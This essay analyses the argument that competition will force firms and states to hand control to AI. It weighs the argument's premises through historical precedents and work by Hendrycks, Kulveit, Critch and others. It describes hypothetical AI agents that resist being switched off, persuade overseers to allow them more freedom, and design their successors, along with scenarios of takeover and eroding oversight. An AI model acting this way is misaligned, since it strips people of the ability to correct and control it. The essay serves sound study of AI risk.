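# Does Competition Force Humans to Hand Control to AI? The Competitive-Displacement Argument

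## The argument and its four premises

The competitive-displacement argument holds that firms, laboratories and states that keep people in charge of their AI systems will lose to rivals that do not, so human control erodes even if all of them would rather keep it. Versions of the argument appear in writing on AI risk, on automation in business and on military competition. In each version people hand over control themselves, usually for reasons that look sound at the time, so the argument does not require an AI that seizes power.

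An invented example shows the mechanism. Two freight brokers, Alder and Birch, license the same AI system, which reads each shipper's request and drafts a price. Alder sends the price immediately. Birch has an employee approve it first, which takes about ten minutes. Suppose this review costs Birch $10 a quote, with $4 going to the employee's time and $6 lost in margin when shippers book elsewhere during the wait. The employee also catches errors that would cost $1,000 each. If one quote in 200 contains such an error, Alder loses an average of $5 a quote that Birch saves, so Alder is still $5 a quote ahead. If one quote in 50 does, Alder's average loss rises to $20 a quote, and it is $10 behind.

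*Delegation* means letting an AI system make decisions or take actions that a person previously handled. In the example, both brokers have delegated the drafting, but only Alder has delegated the sending. *Human review* means a person checking a particular AI decision before or after it takes effect. *Review latency* is the time the decision waits for that person, which is ten minutes in the example. The *performance gap* is the advantage in speed, cost or quality that an actor gains by removing human control. An actor *over-delegates* when it hands over more than the system's reliability justifies, so that expected losses exceed gains, as Alder does when the system makes one error in fifty.

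*Human control* is the practical ability of people to set aims, refuse or correct decisions, and take authority back. It is wider than review. Nobody reviews Alder's decisions, but its owner still has plenty of control, having chosen the freight business and set a minimum price, and being able to read last week's quotes and cancel the licence. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that most writing on the subject never defines what people stand to lose. They propose a similar definition, that control is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They add that control exists at different levels, so losing a lower one need not mean losing a higher one. They also treat control as relative to somebody, so one group can be in control of a situation that another group has lost control of.

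The levels correspond to a difference between *execution*, which is choosing and carrying out the means to a given aim, and *goal-setting*, which is choosing the aim and its limits. The vaguer the instruction, the more goal-setting it hands to the machine. "Quote this load at cost plus 12 percent" delegates almost entirely execution, whereas "grow the business" lets the machine decide which customers to drop and how much risk to run. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, imagines a company shifting from delegating execution to delegating goal-setting in its advertising. After a year of supplying detailed descriptions, the company finds it more efficient to ask for a new campaign based on past successes.

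### The reconstruction

Set out in steps, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. An actor that removes human control gains a performance gap over actors that keep it, and the gap lasts.
2. *Selection*, the process by which actors with worse results shrink, fail, fall to conquest or give way to replacements, is strong enough that the gap decides who survives.
3. Rivals cannot achieve *coordination*, meaning any arrangement, by agreement, law or repeated dealing, that lets them keep human control together.
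4. The loss has the property of *irreversibility*: people who want control back can no longer get it at a cost they could bear.

Therefore humans lose control, even if every actor would have preferred to keep it.

Authors rarely state all four premises together. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), an essay on national security and advanced AI, briefly states three of them: competitors outpace those who refuse to let AI guide decisions, each gain in efficiency deepens dependence on AI, and eventually nobody can remove AI from essential infrastructure without risking collapse. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) likewise expect those who resist competitive pressure to be replaced by those who give in to it.

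The competitive-displacement argument differs from similar arguments in claiming that people will hand over control even when they would prefer not to. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a work on law and AI, gives the commercial version, in which competition could force even companies that would like to keep their human employees to replace them. In AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, by contrast, AI systems receive most decisions because they become much better than people at making them. That argument doesn't require competition, since a monopolist or a world government could also delegate to a machine because it was better, cheaper or faster. People would delegate under either argument, but the competitive one requires that some do so against their own preference.

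The argument needs each premise, as the freight brokers show. Without a performance gap there is no pressure. With an error rate of one in fifty, Alder is the firm that has to change. The gap also has to last, because a firm with savings can survive a bad year, and Birch might use the year to cut its latency, say by approving only the largest quotes.

Without strong selection, Birch earns less than Alder and stays in business. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian argued that markets select for positive profits, which is a much weaker test than maximum profits. If Birch makes $30 a quote and Alder $35, both pass. The gap drives Birch out of business only if Alder spends its advantage on lower prices, or on something else customers want, until Birch's margin is gone. Alchian wrote that success depends on a firm's position relative to its actual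 competitors, as in a race where the fastest runner wins even if everyone loafs.

If rivals can coordinate, the two brokers can agree to keep approvals, or a regulator can require them. Both then pay for review, and neither loses business to the other. The premise is that no such arrangement will hold, typically because each side does better by breaking it, as in the prisoner's dilemma. This is a broad claim, since it has to be true of private agreements, statutes and habits of reciprocity, everywhere a rival could come from. Hendrycks allows that "unprecedented global and economic coordination" could prevent the competitive struggle, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* looks to law to sustain commitments to human participation under that pressure.

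Without irreversibility, the loss of control is temporary. Alder has a bad winter, hires approvers and carries on. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) likewise argues that, for civilisation as a whole, delegation alone does not amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. The premise about coordination is also weaker without irreversibility, because rivals who failed to agree beforehand get another chance once the damage is visible.

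### Elimination, imitation and anticipation

Historians of technology have a saying that a new technology merely opens a door and forces nobody through it. Allan Dafoe, a scholar of AI governance, replied in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours that military and economic competition "forces us through". He argued that once one group adopts a technology, the pressure eventually reaches all the others, who either adopt it too or lose their resources to the fitter group. Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences disagrees. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he follows the historian Alex Roland in holding that people both open the door and decide whether to walk through it. Part of this disagreement is about what "forces" means, and there are three ways rivalry could bring about the handover.

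Elimination is displacement in the literal sense. Birch refuses to change, loses money and closes, and the average freight broker now has no approver, although no broker changed its policy. Alchian gave a similar example about wages. Suppose wages rise and every businessman tells a survey that he does not adjust his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour relative to capital still have lower costs and better odds of survival, so the industry shifts toward them.

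Imitation can spread a practice without any firm failing, as long as one firm visibly succeeds. Birch's managers see Alder prosper without an approver and remove their own. Alchian thought copying was the natural response to uncertainty. Managers who cannot work out the best course look for whatever successful firms have in common, and following convention also spares them a decision that would look inexcusable if it went wrong. They can easily copy the wrong feature, since Alder may owe its growth to a good sales team.

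Under anticipation, there is not even a winner yet. Birch's managers hear that competitors are about to drop approvals, and they dismiss the approver before losing any customers. Many everyday examples of AI pressure look like this. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a book-length case against building general AI, describes students who use AI for their assignments because others clearly do, and companies that scramble to adopt it for competitive reasons.

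Only elimination requires actual selection. Imitation and anticipation require people to believe in it, and that belief can be mistaken. If every broker expects a gap that does not exist, the whole trade can over-delegate, leaving no careful rival whose results would reveal the mistake. The remedies also differ. Good information about error rates would stop brokers from over-delegating by mistake, but it would not help Birch if it really is losing $5 a quote.

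### A weak conclusion and a strong one

"Humans lose control" can describe two different outcomes. On the weak reading, humans stop reviewing some tasks, as they have with quotes at Alder. On the strong reading, humans permanently stop setting aims. No owner, voter or regulator decides what the freight business is for, and none of them could go back to deciding it.

The premises mean different things for the weak conclusion and the strong one. The weak conclusion requires a gap between firms that review decisions and firms that do not. The strong conclusion also requires a gap between a firm whose AI chooses the firm's aims and a firm whose AI does everything except choose them. The arithmetic of the two brokers does not bear on this second gap, because both brokers have owners who want a profit.

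Evidence for the weak conclusion is nevertheless often used to support the strong one. *Keep the Future Human* is unusually open about this step. It lists students, companies, and artists and programmers who fear that others will undercut their rates, and concedes that these cases feel like "pressured delegation, but not control loss". It then imagines a higher-stakes case, in which an AI gives a chief executive or military commander such consistently good advice that the human role shrinks to clicking approval. This case is an extrapolation from the observed ones. *Superintelligence Strategy* moves similarly from systems that write emails to systems that supervise departments to an economy nobody can switch off. The passage is a narrative and doesn't measure how far anyone has gone along that path.

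The best current figures on delegation to AI come from the companies that build the most capable models. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety research group Apollo Research, divides delegation at these companies into carrying out work, reviewing it, and making decisions, meaning setting research directions and authorising consequential steps such as a model's release. The companies have gone furthest in delegating the work itself, and Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 90 percent of the code that the company merges. They are also quickly delegating review. Automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. The report estimates that staff there review about one part in a million of what the agents do, or less.

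These numbers are very strong evidence for the weak conclusion. But decision-making is the least advanced of the three, and people still set the higher-level directions and make the consequential go/no-go decisions. Pistillo and colleagues expect competitive pressure to make people hand these over too. They point to an Anthropic project in which AI agents designed every experiment and a human's only meaningful role was to set the direction. That is close to the handover they expect, but a human still chose the direction. Anthropic's estimate that Claude now leads 26 percent of the company's research and development work, up from under 1 percent in February 2026, is harder to interpret, because leading a project can mean choosing its steps or choosing its purpose.

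People may review only a tiny share of decisions and still control the most important ones, as shareholders can while reviewing almost nothing a company does. But less review can also weaken that control. An owner who never sees a quote cannot know whether the system still follows the minimum price, and Pistillo and colleagues worry that once agents set research priorities, people may lose sight of which goals the agents are pursuing. Counting unreviewed decisions therefore will not settle whether the weak outcome tends to grow into the strong one.

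### What would count as evidence

A good test of the performance gap would compare the same AI doing the same work with and without human control, count the failures on each side, and repeat the comparison as models improve. A gap that persisted or widened would support the premise, while one that closed when firms reviewed a sample of decisions, or disappeared after counting accidents, would weaken it. Partial measures are misleading. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for human input, which implies that a session with no waiting would finish in a fifth of the time. But the waiting includes pauses for new instructions as well as for approvals, and the figure leaves out any mistakes the people prevented.

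Testing the selection premise requires different evidence, namely a comparison over several years of otherwise similar rivals with and without human control. The premise gains support if the firms with human control shrink or close more often because of that control. It loses support if they survive at somewhat lower profit, or if losses ruin the firms that delegated most. The rate at which firms adopt AI is weak evidence, because imitation and anticipation would produce the same rate. A thriving company without human reviewers is also weak evidence unless we know how many others dropped their reviewers and failed, since some firms succeed by luck. Alchian illustrated the role of luck with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, each pair playing until the first winner's lead is gone. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, about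 a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years.

The test of the coordination premise is whether rivals keep to a rule that puts them at a real disadvantage. If they do, that counts against the premise. If the rule collapses, or business moves to places without it, that counts in favour. Rivals that keep people in charge when they lose nothing by it provide no evidence either way. Jedlička would look beyond treaties and statutes. He objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that reinforces the trend, and leave out organised resistance and open conflict. On his account, campaigns and backlashes that slow delegation are evidence, and so are those that fail.

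The irreversibility premise is hard to test because it claims that something can never happen. An organisation that puts people back in charge with tolerable losses is a clear counterexample, at least for its own scale and kind of work. An organisation that tries and fails, because the skilled staff have gone or because nothing runs without the system, is weaker evidence for the premise, since it may succeed later or by accepting greater losses. The conditions that Sienicki and Sienicki list are easier to check in advance. An observer can ask whether anyone still holds the right to overrule the system, whether a working replacement exists, and whether some institution has the power to change the arrangement.

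## How the argument developed, from Marx to AI risk

The competitive-displacement argument builds on an idea much older than AI, that rivalry can make people do what none of them would have chosen. Writers first applied it to factory owners, firms and states. These early versions differ from the AI version on whether the competition still requires people and whether it can end.

### Marx and the mill owners

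Karl Marx set out the reasoning in *Capital Volume One* (1867), while discussing the length of the working day. He argued that English manufacturers worked children to exhaustion because free competition acted on each owner as an external law that he had to obey. The outcome, he wrote, did not depend on "the good or ill will of the individual capitalist".

Marx's best evidence is in a footnote. Early in 1863, 26 firms with large potteries in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, petitioned for a law to limit children's working hours. They said they deplored the existing hours but that no agreement among manufacturers could prevent them. Marx later added a case in which manufacturers did agree. Cotton was expensive, and the mill owners of Blackburn arranged to run shorter hours until about the end of November 1871. The richer owners, who both spun and wove, used the drop in output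 to expand at the expense of the small ones. The small owners then urged their own workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised money for it.

Marx supplied the idea that competitors' motives hardly matter. He also supplied early evidence for the coordination premise, since these owners wanted restraint but could not arrange it privately. But the same chapter describes how a law eventually worked where private agreement had failed. Parliament passed five labour laws between 1802 and 1833 but voted no money to enforce them. The Factory Act of 1833 capped the hours of children and teenagers in textile mills, but for ten years inspectors complained that owners evaded it by moving children between shifts that nobody could track. Owners who obeyed the Act petitioned Parliament about rivals who did not. By 1850 the law set a 60-hour week for the workers it covered, with uniform starting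 and stopping times that an inspector could check.

Foreign competition did not undo the law either. Marx cites an inspector's report from 1855 that Prussian factory workers worked at least ten hours a week more than English ones, yet he describes 1860 as an unparalleled year for the English cotton trade. English mills had better machinery than most of their rivals, which may have offset some loss from the shorter week. The case shows that one country can keep such a rule for years while competitors abroad don't follow it, at least when it has another advantage over them.

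### Selection without intent

The owners Marx describes feel the pressure of competition, complain about it and give in. Alchian showed in 1950 that the same result could come about even if nobody felt that pressure. He had worked on military systems analysis at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a history of his early career, traces his interest in uncertainty to that work.

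He asks the reader to imagine thousands of travellers setting out from Chicago, each on a road picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an onlooker might credit them with foresight. If someone moves the petrol to a different road, the traffic shifts there too, although no traveller has changed route.

This is the selection premise in its purest form. It makes the argument harder to escape, because the outcome does not depend on good intentions or even good judgement. Later writers sometimes forgot its limits. Selection works only on practices that somebody tries. It also favours whatever the conditions reward, so whoever controls the conditions can change the result, as Parliament did for the mills.

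Economists soon disagreed about how much selection could do. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that selection helps to justify treating firms as if they maximised their returns, since firms that fail to do so lose resources. The *Special Issue Introduction* to a collection on evolutionary theories of organisation notes that this goes further than Alchian, who held that survivors need only beat their actual rivals. Sidney Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, raised the more damaging objection that selection may be weak or slow. Selection can spread a practice only if the firms that profit from it stick to it and use their profits to grow. A firm may stumble on a good policy one year and drop it the next, or pay its profits out to shareholders and stay the same size. If conditions change faster than weak firms fail, selection never finishes removing them.

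### States with no parliament above them

Mill owners could get a law from Parliament, but states have no such authority above them. Kenneth Waltz built an influential theory on that fact in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He described two processes that push states toward similar behaviour. Through competition, states that look after themselves badly lose wealth or security, and others copy the states that do well, so rivals end up with similar weapons and strategies. Through socialisation, states adopt the conduct that other states expect of them. Waltz's example was the Bolsheviks, who came to power in Russia scorning conventional diplomacy but were practising it within a few years.

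Waltz greatly strengthened the coordination premise by arguing that nobody can hold a state to its promises. He gave less support to selection, because he accepted that states rarely die. In his theory, states change mainly through copying and socialisation, which is closer to brokers imitating successful rivals than to unsuccessful brokers going bankrupt.

Historical evidence suggests that rivalry speeds up the spread of technology. *Technological Change and the International System*, a study of the past two hundred years, found that states adopted new technologies faster when power was spread more evenly among them. It also found that government policies to promote adoption were related to worries about international competition. This is good support for anticipation, since states were acting to avoid becoming vulnerable. It is weaker support for the argument as a whole, because railways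 and telegraphs changed what governments could do, but governments still decided how to use them.

Dafoe combined the economic and military strands of the argument in his 2015 article *On Technological Determinism*. Historians and sociologists had long argued about whether technology drives history or people shape technology, and he proposed that both could be right at different scales. At small scales, inventors, firms and users make choices that could have gone otherwise. Over long periods and many societies, military and economic competition narrows the range of arrangements that last, so technology seems to have a direction of its own. He called this mechanism "military–economic adaptationism". The distinction matters for AI because a handover that takes place within ten years at a handful of companies may well fall at the small scale, where individual choices still affect the outcome.

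### The move to machines

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had already applied the reasoning to intelligent machines. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would create superhuman intelligence, probably between 2005 and 2030, and that nobody could stop it. He argued that even if every government were terrified of the prospect, advances in automation bring such large economic, military and even artistic advantages that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

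Vinge also argued that building rules into a superhuman machine strict enough to make it safe would make it clearly inferior to versions without them, so competition would favour the dangerous versions. This is an early statement of the performance gap for AI, with human control itself as the handicap. The argument depends on the size of that handicap, which Vinge asserted but did not estimate. He also gave no example of a real ban that had failed in the way he described. The Factory Acts are only a partial counterexample, because a country that closes its mills two hours early loses some output, while Vinge thought a country without superhuman intelligence might lose everything.

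Vinge thought people still had some influence over the outcome. He compared the situation to an avalanche, which small things can trigger and perhaps steer. He wanted more research on combining people with computers, including chess tournaments for human-computer teams.

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines people copying their minds onto computers. The copies begin to buy abilities they used to have themselves. A copy might rent arithmetic from a specialist supplier, then language, then an "executive" module that reads its goals and manages its affairs to suit them. Copies that prefer to do these things themselves are less efficient, and over time they lose out to competitors that outsource them. The result could be a rich and complex society in which nobody is conscious.

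In the essay, Bostrom also answers Winter. He agrees that selection can be very slow. Couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support, although natural selection favours large families. But he points out that human reproduction is slow too. A population of minds that could copy themselves might double in days, and then selection would act almost at once. The same could be true of AI systems, which a successful firm can copy much faster than it can train staff.

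It also asks what being outcompeted means. The losers might lose everything and die out, or they might keep what they have while their share of the world's wealth shrinks toward nothing. Bostrom considers both outcomes disasters, the second because of the opportunities lost, but they leave people with very different amounts of control. Someone with a tiny share can still run her own life and perhaps protect it by law.

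Finally, Bostrom extends the coordination premise to the whole world. A country could tax outsourcing and subsidise people who keep their own abilities, but it would fall behind countries that did not, and it might foresee this and abandon the policy early. He concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could steer the process. He says a singleton could take many forms, including a democratic world government or a stable alliance of leading powers. Bostrom does not predict the bad outcome, and he sees no strong reason either for or against assuming that evolution tends that way by default.

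Kaj Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, illustrates a later version of the argument with an experiment from the 1960s. The biologist Sol Spiegelman put strands of viral RNA in test tubes with everything they needed to be copied. The strands lost most of their length, because shorter ones copied faster, and the stripped-down variant, known as Spiegelman's monster, took over. Sotala argues that technology will put people under similar pressure. As it removes the constraints that made human traits useful, people will be tempted to drop those traits, and "if you don't do it, then someone else will". The analogy makes the argument look stronger than it is, because only copying speed mattered in the test tube, whereas customers, courts and voters also influence which firms do well.

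Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) is the essay that did most to popularise this reasoning among people who worry about AI. Its title refers to the biblical god of child sacrifice, by way of Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. The essay describes "multipolar traps", in which rivals competing for one thing can gain an advantage by giving up something else they all value. Once one rival does so, the others must follow or lose out to those who do. Alexander's examples include arms races, cancer and governments cutting taxes to attract business. The competition between factories that Marx described is therefore one case of a much more general pattern.

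Alexander also explained why life isn't already as bad as this suggests. Some competitors have resources to spare. Bodies have limits, so even a slave owner has to let people eat and sleep. Firms need to please their customers and workers. People sometimes coordinate. He expected technology to wear away several of these protections. His remedy was a "Gardener", an entity close to Bostrom's singleton that would be devoted to human values and powerful enough to stop the competition. Alexander was reading Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* the month he wrote the essay.

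*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a post on the blog Nintil, objected that Alexander was too pessimistic. It says he seems to assume that people are 100 percent selfish, and that assuming 95 percent would be enough for decency to win. That is a fair reply where decent actors can absorb the cost of being decent, but their decency does not help where the cost drives them out of the market. So who is right again depends on how strong selection is.

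Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, tied the argument to how machine learning works in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. Machine learning is good at pursuing goals that people can measure, such as the number of crimes reported to the police, and worse at pursuing what they really want, such as safety. Jason Collins (2026), in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, describes the essay as a precursor of later work on gradual disempowerment, in which human reasoning can no longer compete. Christiano expected that some states might slow down but would fall behind economically and militarily. His essay added the possibility that the performance gap measures the wrong things. A firm without human control might beat its rivals on every published figure while doing worse at what its owners and customers care about, and those figures would still determine which firms survived.

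Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, wrote the version closest to Marx. His 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* tells a story about companies that adopt AI management tools. The most automated companies grow fastest and increasingly trade with one another, until people can no longer stop them, even as their production uses up resources that humans need to live. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning that the outcome stays the same if one company or AI system is replaced by another. Making each AI obedient to its owner may therefore not be enough, and Marx had said much the same about replacing a cruel mill owner with a kind one. But Critch's story supposes this robustness and does not demonstrate it, and a process that does not depend on particular agents can still depend on rules, as Marx's did. Later writers, including Hendrycks, applied the evolutionary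 argument directly to companies and militaries.

### Whether the competition needs people

In Marx's account, competition was brutal to workers, but owners could not do without them. If six hours' work covers a worker's keep and he works twelve, the owner gets what he produces in the other six, so an owner with no workers gets nothing. Marx compared capital to a vampire that "only lives by sucking living labour". Any one worker was easy to replace, but the mills needed large numbers of them, and in the boom of 1860 a deputation from Lancashire went to London to ask for poor children from the workhouses. Workers' physical limits also restricted the length of the working day, as they do in Alexander's essay.

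The AI version removes this dependence. If machines can do the work, and later the managing, a firm can cut people out without losing its source of profit. Collins summarizes *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an essay by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, as claiming that states and companies that do not need people will not care about them. This probably overstates how far care depends on need, since governments already spend heavily on people too old to work. But those people vote, and many of them once paid taxes, so this spending is weak evidence of how people would be treated in a world where nobody's work matters.

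Marx thought the compulsion would end because of this same dependence. As large firms absorbed small ones, he expected capital to collect in fewer hands while the factories brought workers together, trained them and organised them, until the workers took over. This did not happen in the countries he had most in mind, where unions and legislation softened the competition and private ownership survived. In both his forecast and the actual outcome, workers had power because they were useful, and a defender of the AI version can reasonably reply that machines would take this power away.

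That reply rules out one way out but leaves the others. In Alchian's example, the drivers who can keep going change whenever the petrol moves to another road, and Bostrom thought a singleton could rewrite the conditions of competition even after a long struggle. Waltz expected rivalry to last as long as no authority stands above states, but rivalry can last without states permanently losing anything. The claim that humans would lose control permanently therefore has to rely on the most recent versions of the argument. Their clearest cases are scenarios in which the people who would want control back have lost their resources or died.

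## The case that competition compels handover

Four works make the strongest modern version of the argument, agreeing on the outcome but explaining it differently. Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, relies on natural selection. Kulveit and colleagues start from society's need for human work. The other two focus on the speed of automated business and on people's fear of falling behind.

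### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks begins with the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. None of these conditions requires genes. Companies already adapt AI systems to different tasks, developers build new versions from old ones, and customers leave bad products for better ones.

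He also cites an equation that George Price published in 1970, which describes how the average of a trait changes between generations. If copies are exact, it reads

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is the trait, w is the number of successors an individual leaves, and a bar marks an average. In words, a trait becomes more common if those who have it leave more successors. Suppose half the AI agents in a trade act without human approval, and each leaves 1.2 successors for every one left by an agent that waits for approval. The share acting without approval rises from 50 to about 55 percent in one generation and reaches 86 percent after ten. If the figure is 1.01 successors, the share after ten generations is only about 52 percent.

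So the conditions determine the direction of change but not its speed. Hendrycks accepts this, writing that the argument leaves "only a question of evolutionary pressure's intensity". But the selection premise is mostly about intensity. His best reply, which resembles Bostrom's, is that digital populations can turn over fast enough for even a small advantage to add up.

He then tells a story, which he labels speculative, about how control passes from people to machines. At first, staff check the AI's work carefully. After months or years without a correction, the company drops the checks to save money. Its instructions become vaguer. An agent with an open-ended task needs resources to carry it out, so the company gives it bank accounts, authority over other AIs and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to do the same fall behind their competitors.

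Up to this point in the story people make every decision, but competition also affects which AI systems they end up with. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the second sometimes makes money where the first cannot, and companies copy it. Agents that are hard to switch off also tend to outlast those that are easy to remove. Hendrycks calls such traits "selfish", meaning that they help the agent spread at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends anything. In the last part of the story, these agents persuade their overseers to allow them more freedom, become part of power grids and financial systems, and design their own successors.

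The first half of this story is much easier to believe than the second. Managers routinely stop checking a new employee's work after a good year. The second half depends on how well courts and customers punish misconduct. If fines reliably exceed the profits from misconduct, law-abiding agents will spread instead.

Hendrycks also cites the history of computer chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, using explicit rules that people could inspect. Twenty years later, AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules of the game. It could easily have beaten Deep Blue, but it was much harder to understand. Hendrycks concludes that competition led developers to give up control voluntarily. Competition did favour a system that people understood less well, but the developers still decided what both programs were for and could switch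 either of them off.

### Why other institutions might not stop it

One objection is that governments or public opinion would intervene. Kulveit and colleagues reply that economies, cultures and states serve people mainly because these systems depend on people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and about 60 percent of national output has long gone to labour. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can fill these roles, elections and consumer choice may survive, but the dependence on people that gave them much of their force will weaken.

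The authors list four incentives that would push firms in this direction, including competitive pressure. Another is scale, since firms can copy AI systems but have to train people. A third is that employers have to pay minimum wages and social security contributions and meet safety standards, while AI labour carries few such costs. A government could close this governance gap by taxing AI work as it taxes wages, so the gap supports the argument only if governments fail to act.

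The fourth incentive, "anticipatory disinvestment", takes effect before AI is good enough to do the job. People stop training for work they expect to lose, and firms stop training them. Firms then need the AI because too few skilled people are left, so the expectation that AI will take over the work can be self-fulfilling. The loss of skilled people also supports the irreversibility premise, since a firm that wants to bring people back needs people who can do the work.

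Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state can make one another worse as easily as better. Tobacco companies, in their example, used their money to shape both laws and attitudes. A remedy in one area can also move the problem to another. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income. Citizens can still buy things, but the government no longer depends on their taxes, while they rely on it for the income they live on. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to answer less to their citizens. Each state also has its own reason to automate, because it fears falling behind other states.

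The oil comparison is the best evidence here because it concerns real governments that need their people less. But oil states still employ human soldiers and officials, so the comparison cannot show what happens when a government needs almost nobody.

David Duvenaud, one of the authors, told 80,000 Hours that competition would force people out of important work even if everybody loved humans and wanted to empower them. He said, for example, that people would see a hospital as irresponsible if it let a human operate when a machine was better. The example doesn't quite fit, because patients would want the better surgeon even if there were no rival hospital. Duvenaud also said that AI could help people see the danger and coordinate against it, but that it is "not at all clear" whether this would outweigh the harmful pressure.

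### A tempo that only machines can match

*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Hendrycks wrote with the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, gives a reason the performance gap might grow. Once AI-managed businesses set the pace, other businesses need more AI just to keep up.

The freight brokers show how this could work. Birch, which has a person approve each quote, already loses some shippers during the wait. If the shippers get their own AI agents, which compare quotes and book within seconds, Birch may lose nearly every booking even though it is no slower than before. Each firm that delegates therefore causes firms that keep human review to lose more business. This pressure is strongest where customers reward speed. It is much weaker in house sales, where buyers hardly care whether the paperwork takes ten more minutes.

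Rivalry could also make leaders accept risks they would otherwise refuse. Hendrycks imagines commanders who put the chance of losing control of their AI at 10 percent and the chance of losing the war without it at 100 percent. *Superintelligence Strategy* contrasts this kind of gamble with the first atomic test. Some scientists had feared the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton would accept a risk of no more than three in a million. But the commanders' percentages are invented, and the gamble would look foolish if keeping people in charge lowered the chance of winning only slightly.

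In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre applies the argument to individuals, political parties and social movements as well as firms and states. He says they will give up control "because they cannot afford not to". He imagines a chief executive whose entire company works a hundred times faster than she does. If she spends a week on a decision, her staff do nearly two years' work in the meantime. She could still choose the company's general direction, but she would find out about most mistakes long after the company had built on them.

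The last defence might be to keep people as monitors. A legal article, *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), argues that company boards will remain essential only while humans are at least competitive at their tasks, including monitoring. On that view "the erosion of oversight is just a matter of time". This assumes that a board can be replaced by whatever does its tasks better. But directors also have legal duties, and the article notes a view among legal scholars that they must keep some power to overrule an AI in order to fulfil them. Those duties would remain even if a machine monitored better, unless lawmakers changed them.

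### What the advocates support and what they assume

The table sets out the kind of support these works offer for each premise.

| Premise | What the advocates offer | Kind of support | Key phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting performance gap | AI's speed and its record in games; forecasts about firms | Data on what AI can do; assertion about the cost of human control | "a significant competitive disadvantage" (Kulveit and colleagues) |
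| Strong selection | Lewontin's conditions, Price's equation, the history of web browsers | Model and analogy, with no estimate of strength | "only a question of evolutionary pressure's intensity" (Hendrycks) |
| No effective coordination | Arms races, the difficulty of checking on rivals | Analogy and reasoning about incentives | "more an aspiration than a viable plan" (*Superintelligence Strategy*) |
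| Irreversibility | Power grids, lost skills | Analogy and assertion | "no longer permit easy unwinding" (*Superintelligence Strategy*) |

The premise about the performance gap requires AI working alone to beat AI that people supervise. The data instead show that AI can beat people, as Go programs did soon after catching up with the best humans. Hendrycks comes closest to addressing the premise when he says that a jury of adults does worse if toddlers join it. But a toddler on a jury votes on everything, while a reviewer might look only at a few large decisions and stop the ones that are clearly wrong.

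His main example of selection outside biology is the web browser. Users abandoned Internet Explorer, and Microsoft issued its final version in 2022. Microsoft itself survived by switching to Edge, a browser built on the same technology as its rival Chrome. Because Microsoft adapted by imitation, the example fits the idea that competition spreads practices, but it doesn't support the idea that competition drives firms that adopt them late out of business.

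The advocates are least committed to the premise that rivals cannot coordinate, because most of them propose ways to do so. Hendrycks cites arms control treaties and recommends regulating AI like American commercial aviation, where deaths fell by 95 percent in twenty years. Aguirre wants legal limits on computing power, which he thinks governments could enforce because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a voluntary pause, since armies want the abilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. It proposes instead that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. If that worked, it would also let rivals hold back together.

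Kulveit and colleagues are gloomier. They expect limits on AI to serve "mostly as stopgaps", because the more value a limit sacrifices, the more people gain by evading it. In their simplified economic model, wages rise early in automation and then collapse before it is complete. The model assumes that machines eventually take over every task, so it cannot show that they will. But it does suggest a problem for coordination, because workers might be doing well just when they have the most power to resist.

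Depending on a service is different from permanently losing control of it, a distinction Sienicki and Sienicki also draw. To argue that a handover to AI would be irreversible, advocates most often compare it to dependence on the power grid, which nobody can switch off without enormous harm. But governments still regulate the grid and can replace the company that runs it. The advocates describe the dependence in some detail but mostly assume the permanent loss of control.

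### The charge of speculation

Critics can fairly say that much of this is storytelling. The advocates' best answer is that they are describing the direction of a pressure and do not need to predict dates or particular events. Hendrycks points out that people predicted eclipses long before they understood gravity. The comparison is too generous to the argument, because those astronomers had long records of past eclipses and no such record exists for handovers to AI.

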